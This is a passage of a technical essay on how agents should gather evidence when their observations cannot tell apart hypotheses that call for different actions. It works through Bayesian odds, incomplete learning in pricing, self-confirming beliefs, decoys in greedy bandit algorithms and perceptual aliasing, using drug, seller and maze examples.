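# How agents should gather evidence when their observations cannot separate hypotheses that call for different actions

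## One record, two possible worlds, two different right actions

Decision theory studies how an agent, such as a doctor or a computer program, should choose when the payoff of each action depends on facts the agent does not know. The agent considers several hypotheses about how the world works, and under each one some action has the highest expected payoff. Normally the agent acts, sees what happens, and drops the hypotheses that predicted something else. But two hypotheses can call for different actions even though they agree about everything the agent has seen and everything it will see if it carries on as before. More experience of the same kind then does not help the agent choose between them. Often the hypotheses differ over a distinction that nobody has drawn, such as an unmeasured trait of patients that determines which of two drugs works better.

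### How odds freeze

An agent's *record* is everything it has observed and done so far, in order. Bayes' rule gives the arithmetic for learning from a record, and it is simplest in terms of odds. For two hypotheses H1 and H2:

odds after the record = odds before the record × P(record | H1) / P(record | H2)

Suppose a doctor is unsure whether a drug cures 60% of patients or 30%, and starts at even odds. Each cure multiplies the odds in favor of 60% by 0.6/0.3 = 2, and each failure multiplies them by 0.4/0.7 ≈ 0.57. After ten patients and six cures, the odds are about 7 to 1. After a hundred patients and sixty cures, they exceed 200 million to 1. Only the outcomes change the odds. The doctor's own choices don't, because she bases them on the record and would make them with the same probabilities under either hypothesis.

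Two hypotheses are *observationally equivalent* if they give every possible record the same probability. The fraction then equals 1 whether the record covers ten patients or ten million, so the doctor's odds stay where they were before she saw any data. The equivalence may hold whatever the agent does, or only under one course of action, in which case acting differently can produce evidence that separates the hypotheses.

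Frozen odds do no harm if both hypotheses call for the same action. If they call for different actions, any decision rule fails at least half the time in at least one of the two worlds. Call the worlds W0 and W1 and their right actions a0 and a1. A decision rule takes in a record and returns an action, possibly using a coin toss. Because the records have the same distribution in both worlds, the rule returns a0 with the same probability q0 in both, and a1 with the same probability q1. It therefore succeeds with probability q0 in W0 and q1 in W1. It cannot return both actions at once, so q0 + q1 is at most 1, and the smaller of the two is at most one half. Alpay and Alpay (2026) prove this bound in *Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models*, an unreviewed preprint about the personal archives that such models draw on, and note that extra samples from the same process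 do not change it.

The proof depends entirely on the assumption that the distributions are identical. According to Alpay and Alpay, an intervention, a reliable statement of what the person concerned prefers, or a justified restriction on which worlds are possible would undo that assumption. The bound also concerns the worse of the two worlds. An agent with good reason to give W0 a 90% probability can choose a0 every time and expect to be right nine times in ten, but that reason has to come from outside the record.

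Being wrong half the time may matter a lot or a little, depending on the agent's *regret*, the payoff it loses compared with the best action for the true world. *On the Capability Separation Between World-Model Policy Learning and Imitated World-Action Models* (Yu, 2026), also an unreviewed preprint, works out a small case. A learner studies a demonstrator who always takes action 0 and always earns 1/2. Action 1 would earn 1 in one environment and 0 in the other. If the learner picks action 1 with probability p, its regret is (1 − p)/2 in the first environment and p/2 in the second, so its worst-case regret is at least 1/4. If it copies the demonstrator exactly, p = 0 and its regret is 1/2 in the first environment. A single trial of action 1 reveals the environment and brings the regret to zero. Action 1 is here a *separating test*, an action whose outcome has different probabilities under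 the rival hypotheses.

### Two drugs with the same cure rate

In Yu's case the gap in the record is easy to see because nobody ever tried action 1. Such a gap is much harder to spot when the agent has tried every action many times. An example involves two drugs, A and B, and two possible worlds.

| Patients | Cured by A | Cured by B |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform world, all patients | 60% | 60% |
| Split world, type 1 (half of patients) | 90% | 30% |
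| Split world, type 2 (the other half) | 30% | 90% |

In the split world, each drug cures 90% of one half of patients and 30% of the other half, or 60% overall. Suppose doctors assign the drugs independently of type and treat each patient once. Then each patient has a 60% chance of a cure in both the uniform and split worlds, whichever drug they receive, and patients' outcomes are independent. A run of c cures and f failures therefore has probability 0.6^c × 0.4^f in both worlds, so the record of drugs and outcomes can't help distinguish them.

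A randomised trial offers no escape, which may surprise a reader who has learned to think of randomisation as the remedy for hidden variables. It is the remedy for a different problem. Yu gives an example of that one too: a demonstrator sees a hidden coin and picks the action that matches it, and in one environment the outcome follows the action while in the other it follows the coin. The records agree, but only because the demonstrator's choices track the coin, and an experimenter who picked actions at random would soon tell the environments apart. With the two drugs, random assignment is the very thing that guarantees the match. If doctors had some inkling of type and gave 70% of each type its better drug, both drugs would show cure rates of 72%, and the record would no longer fit a uniform world with rates of 60%. (It would fit a uniform world with rates of 72%, so the doctors would need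 some independent reason to expect 60%.)

The statistician Stephen Senn makes the same point about real trials in *Statistical pitfalls of personalized medicine* (2018). He describes a headache trial in which 50% of patients on placebo and 60% of those on paracetamol are free of pain after two hours. These figures would arise if paracetamol worked for everybody on 60% of occasions, or if it always worked for 60% of people. Treating the same patients repeatedly would distinguish the two possibilities. *Avoiding causal fraud in the evaluation of clinical benefits of treatments*, a 2025 paper on Alzheimer's drugs, likewise calls for trials in which each patient receives both treatment and placebo in turn.

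Suppose a laboratory test can reveal a patient's type, and the doctor then gives A to type 1 and B to type 2. This raises the cure rate from 60% to 90% in the split world but leaves it at 60% in the uniform world. If the test had no downside, the doctor might as well run it every time, so suppose its burden is equivalent to losing five cures per hundred patients. Testing and matching then yields a net 85 cures per hundred patients in the split world and 55 in the uniform world, while skipping the test yields 60 in either. The doctor should therefore test in the split world and skip the test in the uniform world, and the two-world bound applies to any rule that works from records of single treatments.

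A doctor who has the test for type can tell the two worlds apart, because outcomes sorted by type look quite different in each. Type is a *decision-relevant distinction* because it changes which drug is best. For a doctor who has never conceived of types, and so neither measures nor represents them, it is an *undiscovered distinction*, and she has no reason to order a test for it. Her record shows two drugs performing equally well, with no sign that anything is missing.

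Medical statisticians can calculate how much a trial like this leaves uncertain. A patient benefits from A over B if A would cure her and B would not. No trial can observe this, because no patient can take only A and only B on the same occasion. *Sensitivity analysis for the probability of benefit in randomized controlled trials* (Ciocănea-Teodorescu, Gabriel and Sjölander, 2025) gives the known limits. If A cures a share p1 of patients and B a share p0, the share who benefit is at least p1 − p0 (or zero, if that is negative) and at most the smaller of p1 and 1 − p0. If both drugs cure 60% of patients, between 0% and 40% would benefit from A over B, and the same share would do worse on A. If we assume that A never does worse than B for any patient, the share who benefit is exactly p1 − p0, which is zero here, but this rules out the split world by assumption rather than by evidence from the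 trial.

None of this shows that split worlds are common. Poulson, Gadbury and Allison (2012), in *Treatment Heterogeneity and Individual Qualitative Interaction*, warn that the best treatment for an individual may differ from the one that average effects favour. *Dealing with heterogeneity of treatment effects*, a 2009 paper, distinguishes treatments that help some groups more than others from treatments that help some groups and harm others, and says the harmful kind of variation may be uncommon. Senn complains that researchers see split worlds too readily. In one of his examples, a study found that one ulcer treatment healed 96% of patients and another healed 92%. A later article concluded that only 1 patient in 25 would benefit from the better treatment, as if those patients were a distinct group that could be identified. The four-point difference could instead reflect a slightly better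 chance of healing for every patient. Such a record doesn't justify inferring either a split or a uniform effect.

### Continue or restart

The drug records contain many events, but the same difficulty can arise when an agent has observed only that nothing has happened yet. In *Monitor Accuracy Isn't the Answer*, an unreviewed preprint, Jain and Vedam (2026) study AI agents that try to fix software faults through a series of calls to a language model. After some number of calls, an attempt has not produced a working repair, and the budget allows one more call. The controller can use that call to continue the current attempt or start a new one.

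Jain and Vedam describe two regimes in which this silence calls for opposite decisions. In the late regime, the current attempt will succeed on the next call, while a fresh attempt would need more than one. In the fast-or-never regime, an attempt succeeds on its first call with probability p and otherwise never succeeds, so the current attempt will fail and a fresh one has probability p of success. Suppose the controller continues with probability α. Its regret, the probability of success it loses by not always taking the better action, is 1 − α in the late regime and pα in the fast-or-never regime. The larger of the two is smallest at α = 1/(1 + p), where both equal p/(1 + p). For p = 1/2, the controller should continue with probability 2/3 to minimize its worst-case regret, which is then 1/3 in either regime.

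Unlike the drug records, the silence provides a little evidence. It has probability 1 in the late regime and 1 − p in the fast-or-never regime, and the difference comes entirely from the first call. With p = 1/2, the first silent call doubles the odds of the late regime, and later silent calls don't change them. A controller that began at even odds ends at 2 to 1 for the late regime and continues. One that began at 9 to 1 against the late regime ends at 9 to 2 against it and restarts, because restarting now has about a 41% chance of success, compared with 18% for continuing. Both controllers have the same record, and more silence will never make them agree. Jain and Vedam conclude that a controller that restarts because an attempt looks stagnant relies on an untested link between how an attempt looks and how it will end.

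Their bound needs one qualification. As p approaches 1, the regret approaches one half, but in the fast-or-never regime a silent first call then almost never occurs, so few controllers will face this large loss.

### Too little data, or the wrong kind

Frozen odds are easy to confuse with the ordinary problem of small samples, which Jain and Vedam's own experiments illustrate. They re-examined 130 runs, five for each of 26 pairings of a task with a model, and asked at six points in each run whether continuing or restarting had the better chance of success. Their procedure favors one option only when the confidence intervals for the two success rates do not overlap, and this never happened in the 103 comparisons for which they had live attempts. Under their formula, five failures in five attempts are still compatible with a success rate of up to about 85%, because the procedure has to guard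 against false alarms across 156 planned comparisons. Ninety failures in ninety attempts would lower that limit to below 10%. Jain and Vedam acknowledge that a different statistical method might have needed fewer runs, but more runs would help in either case.

A trial of the two drugs with a million patients would show that both cure rates are very close to 60%, but it would not change the odds between the uniform world and the split world. The narrow interval around 60% might even mislead a reader into thinking that the important question is settled.

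The agent also doesn't have to find out which hypothesis is true. Suppose the better drug for each type cures 60 + d patients in a hundred and the other drug cures 60 − d. The uniform world has d = 0, the split world has d = 30, and single-treatment records fit every value from 0 to 40 equally well. If testing means five fewer cures per hundred, it produces a net gain when d is above 5 and a net loss when d is below 5. A doctor who learned that d was at least 20 would know to test, even though she couldn't say whether the matched drug cures 80% or 90% of patients. She would have *identified the action*, meaning that all the hypotheses still consistent with her evidence share a best action.

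The formal work makes the same distinction. Jain and Vedam require a summary of past events only to determine which action has the higher value. *Hilbert States for Decision-Making under Partial Observability* (2026), a preprint on choosing with incomplete observations, proves for two actions that losing information does no harm unless it merges situations with opposite preferences. The proof does not require the agent to recover the hidden state. Alpay and Alpay define an ideal rule that returns an action only if it is the single best one in every admissible model, and otherwise returns "unresolved". They distinguish this verdict from the action of postponing. In their example, a diarist is deciding whether to join a church, and two possible worlds share every message and every reported feeling but differ in a preference about commitment that the diarist has not yet expressed. Waiting has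 its own payoff in each world and may be the best choice or a poor one, so the archive's failure to settle the matter is not a reason to wait.

An agent can end up with such a record in three ways. It may never take the action that would tell the hypotheses apart, as in Yu's example. If a false belief leads the agent to avoid that action, the belief can become self-confirming. The agent may also group together cases that need different actions, as the doctor does when she pools patients of both types. Finally, the agent may have no test that can separate the rival hypotheses, because every test available to it has the same outcome probabilities under each of them.

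## How an agent's own choices can stop the telling evidence

An agent that learns by acting chooses the action that looks best given its beliefs, the action determines which outcomes it can observe, and it uses those outcomes to revise its beliefs. This loop usually corrects mistakes, because an action chosen on a false belief tends to turn out differently from what the agent expected. But if the chosen action has the same outcome probabilities under every hypothesis the agent still considers, the outcome doesn't change how likely the agent thinks each hypothesis is. The agent then chooses the same action and again learns nothing about which hypothesis is true. Economists use the term *incomplete learning* for cases where an agent can keep acting and observing forever without finding out.

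### A seller who settles on the middle price

The economist Andrew McLennan published a simple example in 1984. Customers enter a shop one at a time, see a price, and either buy one unit or leave. The seller knows that the chance of a sale at each price follows one of two straight lines, but not which one. *Some People Never Learn, Rationally* (Loertscher and McLennan, 2020) restates the example with a diagram but no numbers, so the numbers here are only an illustration. In the flat world, the chance of a sale at price p is 0.5 − 0.06(p − 5). In the steep world, where customers are more sensitive to price, it is 0.5 − 0.14(p − 5).

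| Price | Flat world: chance of sale, revenue per customer | Steep world: chance of sale, revenue per customer | Expected revenue at even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.29 | 54%, 2.33 | 60%, 2.57 | 2.45 |
| 5.00 | 50%, 2.50 | 50%, 2.50 | 2.50 |
| 6.67 | 40%, 2.67 | 27%, 1.78 | 2.22 |

The best price is 6.67 in the flat world and 4.29 in the steep world. A seller who gives the two worlds even odds and maximizes expected revenue from the next customer charges 5, because her expected revenue at price p is 2.5 − 0.1(p − 5)². The two demand lines cross at 5, so half of her customers buy in either world. Sales at that price never change her odds, and she keeps charging it, although any other price would give her evidence about which world she is in. She loses about 6% of the revenue she could have had in the flat world, or about 3% in the steep one.

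A seller who doesn't start at even odds can still drift toward them. Suppose she gives the flat world a 60% probability. Her best price for the next customer is then about 5.22, where the chance of a sale is 48.7% in the flat world and 47.0% in the steep one. A sale multiplies her odds on the flat world by only 1.04, and a refusal multiplies them by 0.97. As she approaches even odds, her price approaches 5 and she learns less from each customer. With these numbers, no single outcome can move her past even odds, so she stays on the side where she started.

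Under Bayes' rule, her probability tomorrow equals, on average, her probability today. Her belief in the flat world must settle either at certainty or at 50%, where she charges 5, the only price from which she learns nothing. If she ends up certain with probability q, then 0.6 = q × 1 + (1 − q) × 0.5, which gives q = 0.2. She can become certain of the flat world only if it is the true one, which she gave a 60% probability. So if the flat world is true, she finds out with probability 0.2/0.6, or one third, and otherwise her price settles at 5. If the steep world is true, her price always settles at 5.

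### When experiments are worth their cost

This seller cares only about the next customer. A seller who cared about later ones would give up some revenue to learn, for instance by charging one customer a different price. Suppose she thinks the flat world is 50% likely and charges one customer 6. That costs her 0.10 in expected revenue. A sale would raise her probability of the flat world to 55%, and a refusal would lower it to about 47%. Adjusting her price in response would earn her only about 0.0007 more per later customer on average. She would need roughly 150 later customers to recover the cost, or fewer if she ran further experiments. A smaller price change would not be a better bargain, because halving the change divides both the cost and the benefit by about four.

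Whether she experiments therefore depends on how much she values later customers. Economists measure this with a discount factor, the weight an agent gives to the next period relative to the present one. A seller with a factor of zero ignores the future, and one with a factor near one is very patient. McLennan showed that learning can remain incomplete for every discount factor from zero up to some positive limit. The seller knows that an experiment would teach her something and values the knowledge, but correctly judges that it isn't worth the cost.

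The result changes when the seller is very patient. Loertscher and McLennan explain that a seller whose discount factor is close to one generally does badly if she charges an almost uninformative price. As her belief changes, her best price must therefore jump from one side of the crossing price to the other, and at some belief two quite different prices are equally good. She never charges 5, so she never settles there.

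Patience helps less when the agent has only a few separate actions to choose from. Michael Rothschild brought this problem into economics in 1974 with a model of a shop that chooses between two prices and doesn't know how well either sells. After an unlucky run at the better price, each further trial of it appears to cost a fixed amount, which the shop cannot reduce by changing the price only slightly. A shop that discounts the future at all may therefore abandon the better price for good. Easley and Kiefer (1988), in *Controlling a Stochastic Process with Unknown Parameters*, studied a much wider class of problems in which an agent may sacrifice present reward for information. They found that the agent's beliefs settle down under general conditions, but that the best strategy leads to complete learning in only some of these problems.

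The pricing example depends on a barrier at even odds that the seller's belief cannot cross. Loertscher and McLennan show that incomplete learning can occur without such a barrier. Near the belief at which the agent picks the uninformative action, each revision is roughly proportional to the belief's distance from that point. Suppose one outcome halves the distance and the next increases it by half. The distance is then 0.5 × 1.5 = 0.75 of what it was, so equal proportional steps in opposite directions leave the belief closer to the point where learning stops. This pull can hold the belief near that point with positive probability for any finite number of hypotheses. It fails when the evidence mostly shifts probability in directions that bring the belief no closer to that point.

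When there are two hypotheses and a customer either buys or leaves, it is no great coincidence that the lines cross at exactly the price the seller wants to charge. As her belief moves from certainty in one world to certainty in the other, her price moves continuously from 4.29 to 6.67, so it must pass through 5, where the lines cross. If customers could buy nothing, one unit or two, two probabilities would have to be the same in both worlds at the same price, which would be a coincidence. Loertscher and McLennan therefore expect the problem to be typical only when each action has two possible outcomes.

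They also describe an exception, in which the law has fixed the price at 5 for many years and then lets the seller choose. The surviving hypotheses all match the sales observed at 5, so they agree about what happens at that price. The long record at one price has itself produced the crossing point. Similarly, an agent that has long repeated one action has already discarded the hypotheses that wrongly predicted that action's results, and it can tell the remaining ones apart only by doing something else.

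### Beliefs that fit their own evidence

The seller's price of 5 and the seller's belief sustain each other. Game theorists call such a pair of action and belief a *self-confirming equilibrium*. Battigalli, Francetich and colleagues (2019), in *Learning and self-confirming long-run biases*, define it by two conditions. The action must be the best one for the current period given the belief, and the belief must put all its probability on hypotheses under which that action has its true outcome probabilities.

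Neither condition requires the agent to consider the true hypothesis. Imagine another seller who is certain that the chance of a sale is 0.5 − 0.10(p − 5), halfway between the two lines. She too charges 5, and half of her customers buy, as she expected. She is wrong whether the true line is the flat one or the steep one. Her belief is *self-confirming*, meaning that it fits all the evidence produced by the actions it leads her to take. It is also a *learning trap*, a false belief that lasts because it leads the agent to avoid the evidence against it. People also fall into such traps in laboratory experiments. Her case is harder than the undecided seller's, because even a revealing price would not make her believe a hypothesis she had excluded.

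Experimenting sensibly does not guarantee that an agent escapes this problem. In the 2017 working paper that preceded their article, also titled *Learning and Self-confirming Long-Run Biases*, Battigalli and his co-authors connect their definition to Easley and Kiefer's result. Even an agent who cares about the future must end with an action and a belief that form a self-confirming equilibrium. It may experiment for a while, but in the limit it takes the action that is best for the current period given what it believes. Its belief is right about the consequences of that action but may be wrong about those of other actions.

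Battigalli and his co-authors argue that *ambiguity aversion* makes agents more likely to get stuck. An ambiguity-averse agent dislikes unknown probabilities, whatever its attitude to known risks. Their main example is an urn in which a third of the balls are black and the rest are yellow or green in unknown proportions. In each round, the agent bets on black or yellow, wins one euro if it is right, and learns only whether it won. It starts out believing that the share of yellow balls is equally likely to be two thirds, one third or zero. If it always bets on black, it wins a third of the time whatever the share of yellow, so its belief about that share never changes.

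An agent indifferent to ambiguity should try yellow. Averaged over the three possible urns, a yellow bet wins a third of the time, the same as black, so trying it once doesn't lower the agent's expected winnings. If it wins, the chance that another yellow bet will win rises to 5/9. Trying yellow once, then staying with it after a win or returning to black after a loss, beats always betting on black for any agent that cares at all about later rounds.

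The first bet on yellow has a cost for an ambiguity-averse agent, but not for the other agent. The model calculates the bet's expected payoff in each possible urn, applies a curve that gives bad cases more weight, averages the results, and converts the average back into euros. With one strongly curved function that Battigalli and colleagues use in a related example, the first yellow bet is worth about 0.11 euros, compared with 0.33 for black. The benefit of a win in later rounds also shrinks. Under these assumptions, the one-trial plan beats always betting on black only if the agent gives the next round at least 87% of the weight of the present one.

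An ambiguity-averse agent that learns only from its payoffs tends to avoid the actions it could learn from. It prefers actions whose payoff probabilities it already knows, and it learns nothing from them. It can therefore get stuck in what Battigalli and colleagues call a "certainty trap". In earlier work, Battigalli and others found that greater ambiguity aversion enlarges the set of actions an agent can settle on. The 2019 article identifies special conditions under which this set stays the same, though an averse agent may still be less likely to reach the better actions in it.

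Cheap information may not help such an agent either. In another of their examples, the share of yellow balls is either 5/12 or 1/4, and the agent can pay a small fee to see the color of the ball while betting on black. Before the draw, its best plan is to pay, then switch to yellow if the ball is yellow and stay with black otherwise. But after seeing a yellow ball, it would still find the yellow bet too uncertain. By its own standard that bet would be worth 0.321 euros, compared with 0.333 for black, although the plain chance of winning would be about 35%. An agent that foresees this won't pay even a small fee, because it would not use what it learned.

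### Greedy choice and decoys

All these agents weigh probabilities over hypotheses, but many learning algorithms simply find the hypothesis that best fits the record, take the action that is best if that hypothesis is true, add the outcome to the record and repeat. Computer scientists call this *greedy* choice, because it never gives up present reward for information. Shoppers on an online platform also choose greedily when they read everyone's reviews and buy whatever looks best. A shopper who tried an unpopular product would risk a bad purchase, while most of the benefit would go to later shoppers.

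*Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits* (Slivkins, Xu and Zuo, 2025) shows when greedy choice succeeds. In a bandit problem, an agent repeatedly chooses among actions with unknown average rewards and sees only the reward of the action it chose. In a structured bandit problem, the agent also knows a set of possible reward functions, one of which is true. Each function gives an average reward for every action, so the agent can learn about some actions by trying others.

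They call a problem *self-identifiable* if every suboptimal action can be recognized as suboptimal from its true average reward alone. For example, if two slot machines' average payouts are known to add up to 1, a player who discovers that one pays 0.4 knows that the other pays 0.6 and will switch. If the payouts are unrelated, the other machine might pay 0.6 or 0.2, so the player can't tell from the 0.4 whether to switch.

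The hypothesis that the other machine pays 0.2 is a *decoy*. A decoy is a false reward function under which a suboptimal action looks best, and which gives the correct average reward for that action. It is therefore wrong only about the other actions. A problem is self-identifiable exactly when none of the reward functions the agent considers possible is a decoy.

For finite sets of actions and reward functions, Slivkins and colleagues prove that this condition determines whether greedy choice succeeds. If the problem is self-identifiable, the expected total regret of greedy choice grows at most logarithmically with the number of rounds, whatever data the agent starts with. If a decoy exists and the agent starts with one observation of each action, it has a positive probability of taking the decoy's action in every later round, so expected regret grows linearly with the number of rounds.

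Two chance events are together enough to keep the agent on the decoy. First, the initial observations of the other actions happen to resemble the rewards that the decoy assigns to them. The agent never takes those actions again, so it never corrects the impression. Second, the running average for the decoy's own action stays close to its true value in every round. This can happen because large departures become less likely as observations accumulate. The decoy assigns that same true value to the action, so it keeps fitting the record better than any other hypothesis. The two events are independent and each has a positive probability, so both can happen together. Slivkins and colleagues acknowledge that the joint probability may be extremely small, and their general lower bound for it shrinks exponentially as the number of actions grows.

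Greedy choice and Bayesian averaging fail in different cases. A greedy seller who knows only the flat and steep lines always acts on one of them, so she charges either 6.67 or 4.29. If the flat line is true and she charges 4.29, she will see 54% of customers buy instead of the 60% she expected. She learns from this because neither line is a decoy. A Bayesian seller who averages the two lines can get stuck at 5. The greedy seller can get stuck there too if she also considers the line halfway between them. That line is a decoy because it recommends 5 and correctly predicts sales at 5, so she may never leave that price once she starts to favor the line.

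Adding hypotheses can therefore create a decoy that traps a greedy agent, and rich sets of hypotheses usually contain one. Slivkins and colleagues find decoys for almost all instances of several standard problems, including those where rewards are linear in two or more features of an action and those where the agent knows only that similar actions have similar rewards. The results are more favorable when the agent sees a description of each case before it acts. If rewards depend linearly on the descriptions, and the descriptions vary enough, any fixed way of choosing actions yields enough information to work out the whole reward function, so the agent does not need to experiment deliberately. Decoys can return if the descriptions vary in too few respects, and they are again usual if the agent knows only that similar cases have similar rewards.

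### Visiting every state and testing nothing

In the problems so far, a single action at the right moment would tell the hypotheses apart. Sometimes, though, the agent needs to take a particular action after a particular history, and a record can contain both many times without ever containing that action after that history. In an unreviewed preprint, *Exact Distinguishability in Non-Markovian Decision Processes*, Murjani and Patel (2026) give the example of a freight planner who avoids a route for one period after each late delivery on it. The detour makes sense if lateness tends to persist into the next period, and is a waste if it doesn't. The planner's records include shipments on the route and late deliveries, but because of the rule, they never include a shipment directly after a late one on the same route, which is the only observation that could test whether lateness persists.

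Murjani and Patel study *regular decision processes*, in which the probabilities of the next observation depend on the history through a finite-state memory. Their simplest case is based on a T-maze, a corridor that ends in a left and a right arm. The agent can wait or run to the end of the corridor. Waiting shows "left" or "right" with equal probability. In the cue model, the first observation is a cue, and running after it always shows the same side. The blind model has no memory, and running shows either side with equal probability.

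An agent that always waits sees a series of fair coin tosses under both models, so its odds never change. If the cue model is true, the process enters the memory state for "left" half the time and the one for "right" the other half, so the agent visits both over many runs. Visiting every state is therefore not enough to identify the model. A single run after the first observation would be a separating test. If it shows the opposite side, the cue model is false, and if it shows the same side, the odds of the cue model double.

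In a case this small, the missing test is easy to see. For larger models, Murjani and Patel propose a search procedure that they call PEC. It takes two models and the set of actions the agent's current policy allows, and runs both models side by side on the same history. At each point it tracks a pair of memory states, one from each model:

1. Start with the pair of initial states.
2. For each allowed action, check whether the two models give different probabilities for the next observation.
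3. If they do, stop and return the pair of states and the action.
4. Otherwise, follow every allowed action and possible observation to the next pairs, and repeat the check there.
5. If no new pairs remain, report that the models are observationally equivalent under this policy.

The procedure works because the two models give the same probability to a history until it reaches a pair of states at which their predictions differ. The search doesn't have to list every possible history, whose number grows exponentially with length. It visits each pair of states at most once, and its result holds for histories of any length. In tests on 3,700 pairs of models, the result always matched a direct comparison of histories up to a fixed length. The procedure certified an equivalence involving about a million pairs of states in less than five seconds.

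In the T-maze, the procedure reports equivalence if waiting is the only allowed action. To find the missing experiment, the researcher has to repeat the procedure with "run" also allowed. It then returns "run" for the moment after the cue model has stored its first observation. The basic version also assumes that the same actions are available after every history, which is not true of the freight planner. For a rule like the planner's, the search has to track the rule's state along with the states of the two models.

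Even an agent looking for information can easily miss a test that takes several steps. In all four environments that Murjani and Patel studied, the first action of the test teaches the agent nothing by itself. In one environment, the test requires two different actions in sequence. An agent that chose each action for its immediate information never found this test, but an agent that searched over whole sequences did. Random exploration often worked as well as a designed experiment in these small environments, but it did much worse when the test lay at the end of a long corridor. With a corridor of depth eight and 25 runs, the designed experiment produced evidence of about 10¹⁵ to 1 for the true model, compared with about 2.5 to 1 for random exploration (both averaged on a logarithmic scale).

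The procedure compares exact probabilities. If a researcher has estimated the two models from data, small errors will make them appear to disagree almost everywhere, so the comparison needs a tolerance. Choosing a safe tolerance takes more data the more similar the models are. A greater limitation is that someone must already have written down both models. Murjani and Patel suggest that the two might be rival theories in a field, a theory and a model without memory, or the leading candidates from an automated search. They leave open how to decide whether a record identifies the right model within a class whose members nobody has listed.

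For the two drugs with equal cure rates, the procedure could compare the uniform and split worlds and show that the missing experiment is to treat the same patient again. If a patient's type stays the same, a second course of A after A has cured the patient would work 75% of the time in the split world and 60% in the uniform one. But the procedure needs two models to compare, and a doctor who has never thought of patient types has only the uniform one.

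## Cases the agent treats as the same that need different actions

A doctor who has never thought of patient types sees one kind of patient where there are two. Computer scientists call this *aliasing*, which means treating several cases as one even though they differ in what happens next or in which action is best. Aliasing is harmful in the drug example because the two types need opposite treatments, but it can be harmless in other problems.

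The term "perceptual aliasing" became common in research on robots that learn by trial and error. Whitehead and Ballard used it in *Active Perception and Reinforcement Learning* (1990) and explained it at length in *Learning to Perceive and Act by Trial and Error* (1991). Their program learns to move colored blocks. It can attend to only two objects at a time, and it summarizes the scene in 20 bits, which record details such as an object's color and how many blocks sit on top of it. Two different arrangements of blocks produce the same 20 bits if the program attends to parts that look alike.

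Whitehead and Ballard deliberately kept the summary small, because most of a full description of every block would have been irrelevant to the task. But the program must attend to the right objects to learn the task, and it can't work out which objects those are until it has learned something about the task.

*Reinforcement Learning with Perceptual Aliasing* (Chrisman, 1992) gives a simpler example. Whether a robot should back up depends on whether there is a battery charger behind it, but the robot can see only what is in front of it, and that view is the same in both cases.

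### Lost at the sensor or lost in memory

Chrisman's robot could go wrong for two different reasons. If the charger has never come into view, the robot has no observation that shows where it is, so it has to turn around and look. If the robot drove past the charger a minute ago, its earlier observations do show the location, but a robot that acts only on its current view has discarded them and needs a better memory rather than a better camera.

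In *Towards Safe World Models*, a preprint survey of AI systems that predict the consequences of their actions, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) distinguish these two kinds of loss. They imagine a robot approaching an obstacle it can no longer see. If the robot forgets the obstacle's position, it may predict a clear path and fail to stop in time. They also point out that two histories can be interchangeable for predicting reward but differ in something the agent needs to know to choose the safe action.

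We can use the two drugs to measure each kind of loss. Suppose the illness comes back, patients keep their type, and the doctor treats everyone a second time. If she ignores the first outcome, 40% of the second treatments fail. If she repeats a drug that worked and switches after one that didn't, only 22% fail, because the first outcome is a clue to the patient's type. If she learns the type from a laboratory test, 10% fail. Ignoring the first outcome therefore leads to 18 more failures per hundred patients, and not having the test leads to another 12.

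An agent can avoid the first of these losses without remembering everything. *Self-Certification of Representation Adequacy* (Huang, 2026), an unreviewed preprint, cites a 1965 proof by Åström that an agent only needs to keep up-to-date probabilities for the hidden state, given everything it has seen and done. It can forget the rest of its record and still choose as well as before. The doctor, for example, only needs to remember how likely each patient is to be type 1, which is 75% after drug A cures the patient and 12.5% after it fails. Forgetting causes a loss only when the agent's memory lumps together records that give different probabilities.

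But a doctor who believes in the uniform world can't calculate them. In her model, the first outcome has no bearing on the second, so she has no reason to record outcomes by patient. She might keep only the total number of cures for each drug, and so lose the evidence that could have shown her mistake.

### What merging costs

When an agent has to choose one action for a whole group of cases, the loss from merging them is:

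loss = failure rate of the best single action − average failure rate when each case gets its own best action

In the split world, merging the types costs 40% − 10% = 30 failures per hundred patients.

Huang states the formula for any number of groups and any kind of loss. If p(h) is the probability of case h, and ℓ(h, a) is the loss from taking action a in that case, then

total loss = Σ over groups [ minₐ Σₕ p(h) ℓ(h, a) − Σₕ p(h) minₐ ℓ(h, a) ]

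where h runs over the cases in each group. The two terms differ only in whether the agent picks the action before or after it learns which case it faces. Tossing a coin between actions doesn't help, because the failure rate of a mixture is an average of the failure rates of the actions in it, and so is never below the lowest of them. Huang claims no credit for the formula, which is a standard identity in statistics.

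The loss also depends on how common each case is. If a share s of patients are type 1, merging causes 60 × min(s, 1 − s) extra failures per hundred, which is greatest when the types are equally common. Suppose 90% are type 1. Drug A then cures 84% of all patients and B cures 36%, so A looks clearly better in the record. Giving everyone A is the best single policy, but it causes 6 more failures per hundred than matching the drug to the type. If the burden of testing for type is again equivalent to losing five cures per hundred, testing is worthwhile only when the rarer type makes up more than about 8% of patients.

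Treating cases as the same is harmless exactly when one action is best for all of them. Suppose treatment A cures 90% of patients with type 1 of a disease and 50% of those with type 2, while treatment B cures 60% and 30%. A doctor who could tell the types apart would predict outcomes much better, but she would still prescribe A to everyone. If no single action is best for every case, any action the agent picks will be worse than the best one for at least one case. Only cases that occur count, so the same grouping may be harmless in one clinic and harmful in another that sees different patients.

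In the early 1950s, the statistician David Blackwell studied when one source of information is at least as good as another for every decision anyone might face, a problem he called the comparison of experiments. This holds exactly when someone with the better source could imitate the worse one by discarding information or adding noise. Merging cases discards information, so it can never help an ideal decision-maker. But an agent with only one decision to make doesn't need to meet Blackwell's standard. Treating two groups of patients as the same might do no harm when choosing between two drugs, but lead to worse decisions about how long to keep them in hospital.

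Merging cases may disrupt an agent's learning even when the cases share a best action. Whitehead and Ballard describe a row of seven positions that ends at a goal, where stepping right is always best. The agent's sensors give the same reading at the third and sixth positions. The agent uses Q-learning, which estimates how much reward each action will eventually bring. Its estimate for the merged reading lies between the true values of the two positions, so it is too high for the third, which is farther from the goal. At the fourth position, stepping back to the third then looks better than stepping forward, and the agent begins to turn around. Even an agent that starts with the best policy moves away from it and never settles.

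Huang's formula leaves out this kind of harm because it covers only a single choice by an agent that already knows the failure rates. The third and sixth positions call for the same action but differ in what happens afterward, and Q-learning spreads the resulting error to nearby positions.

### Which histories an agent must tell apart

The loss formula also implies that an agent that loses very little can't be merging many cases that need different actions. Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, proves a theorem about memory based on this idea. The agent makes a series of bets on whether some event will follow a given sequence of actions. Its regret is the gap between the best attainable chance of winning and its own, as a fraction of the best attainable chance.

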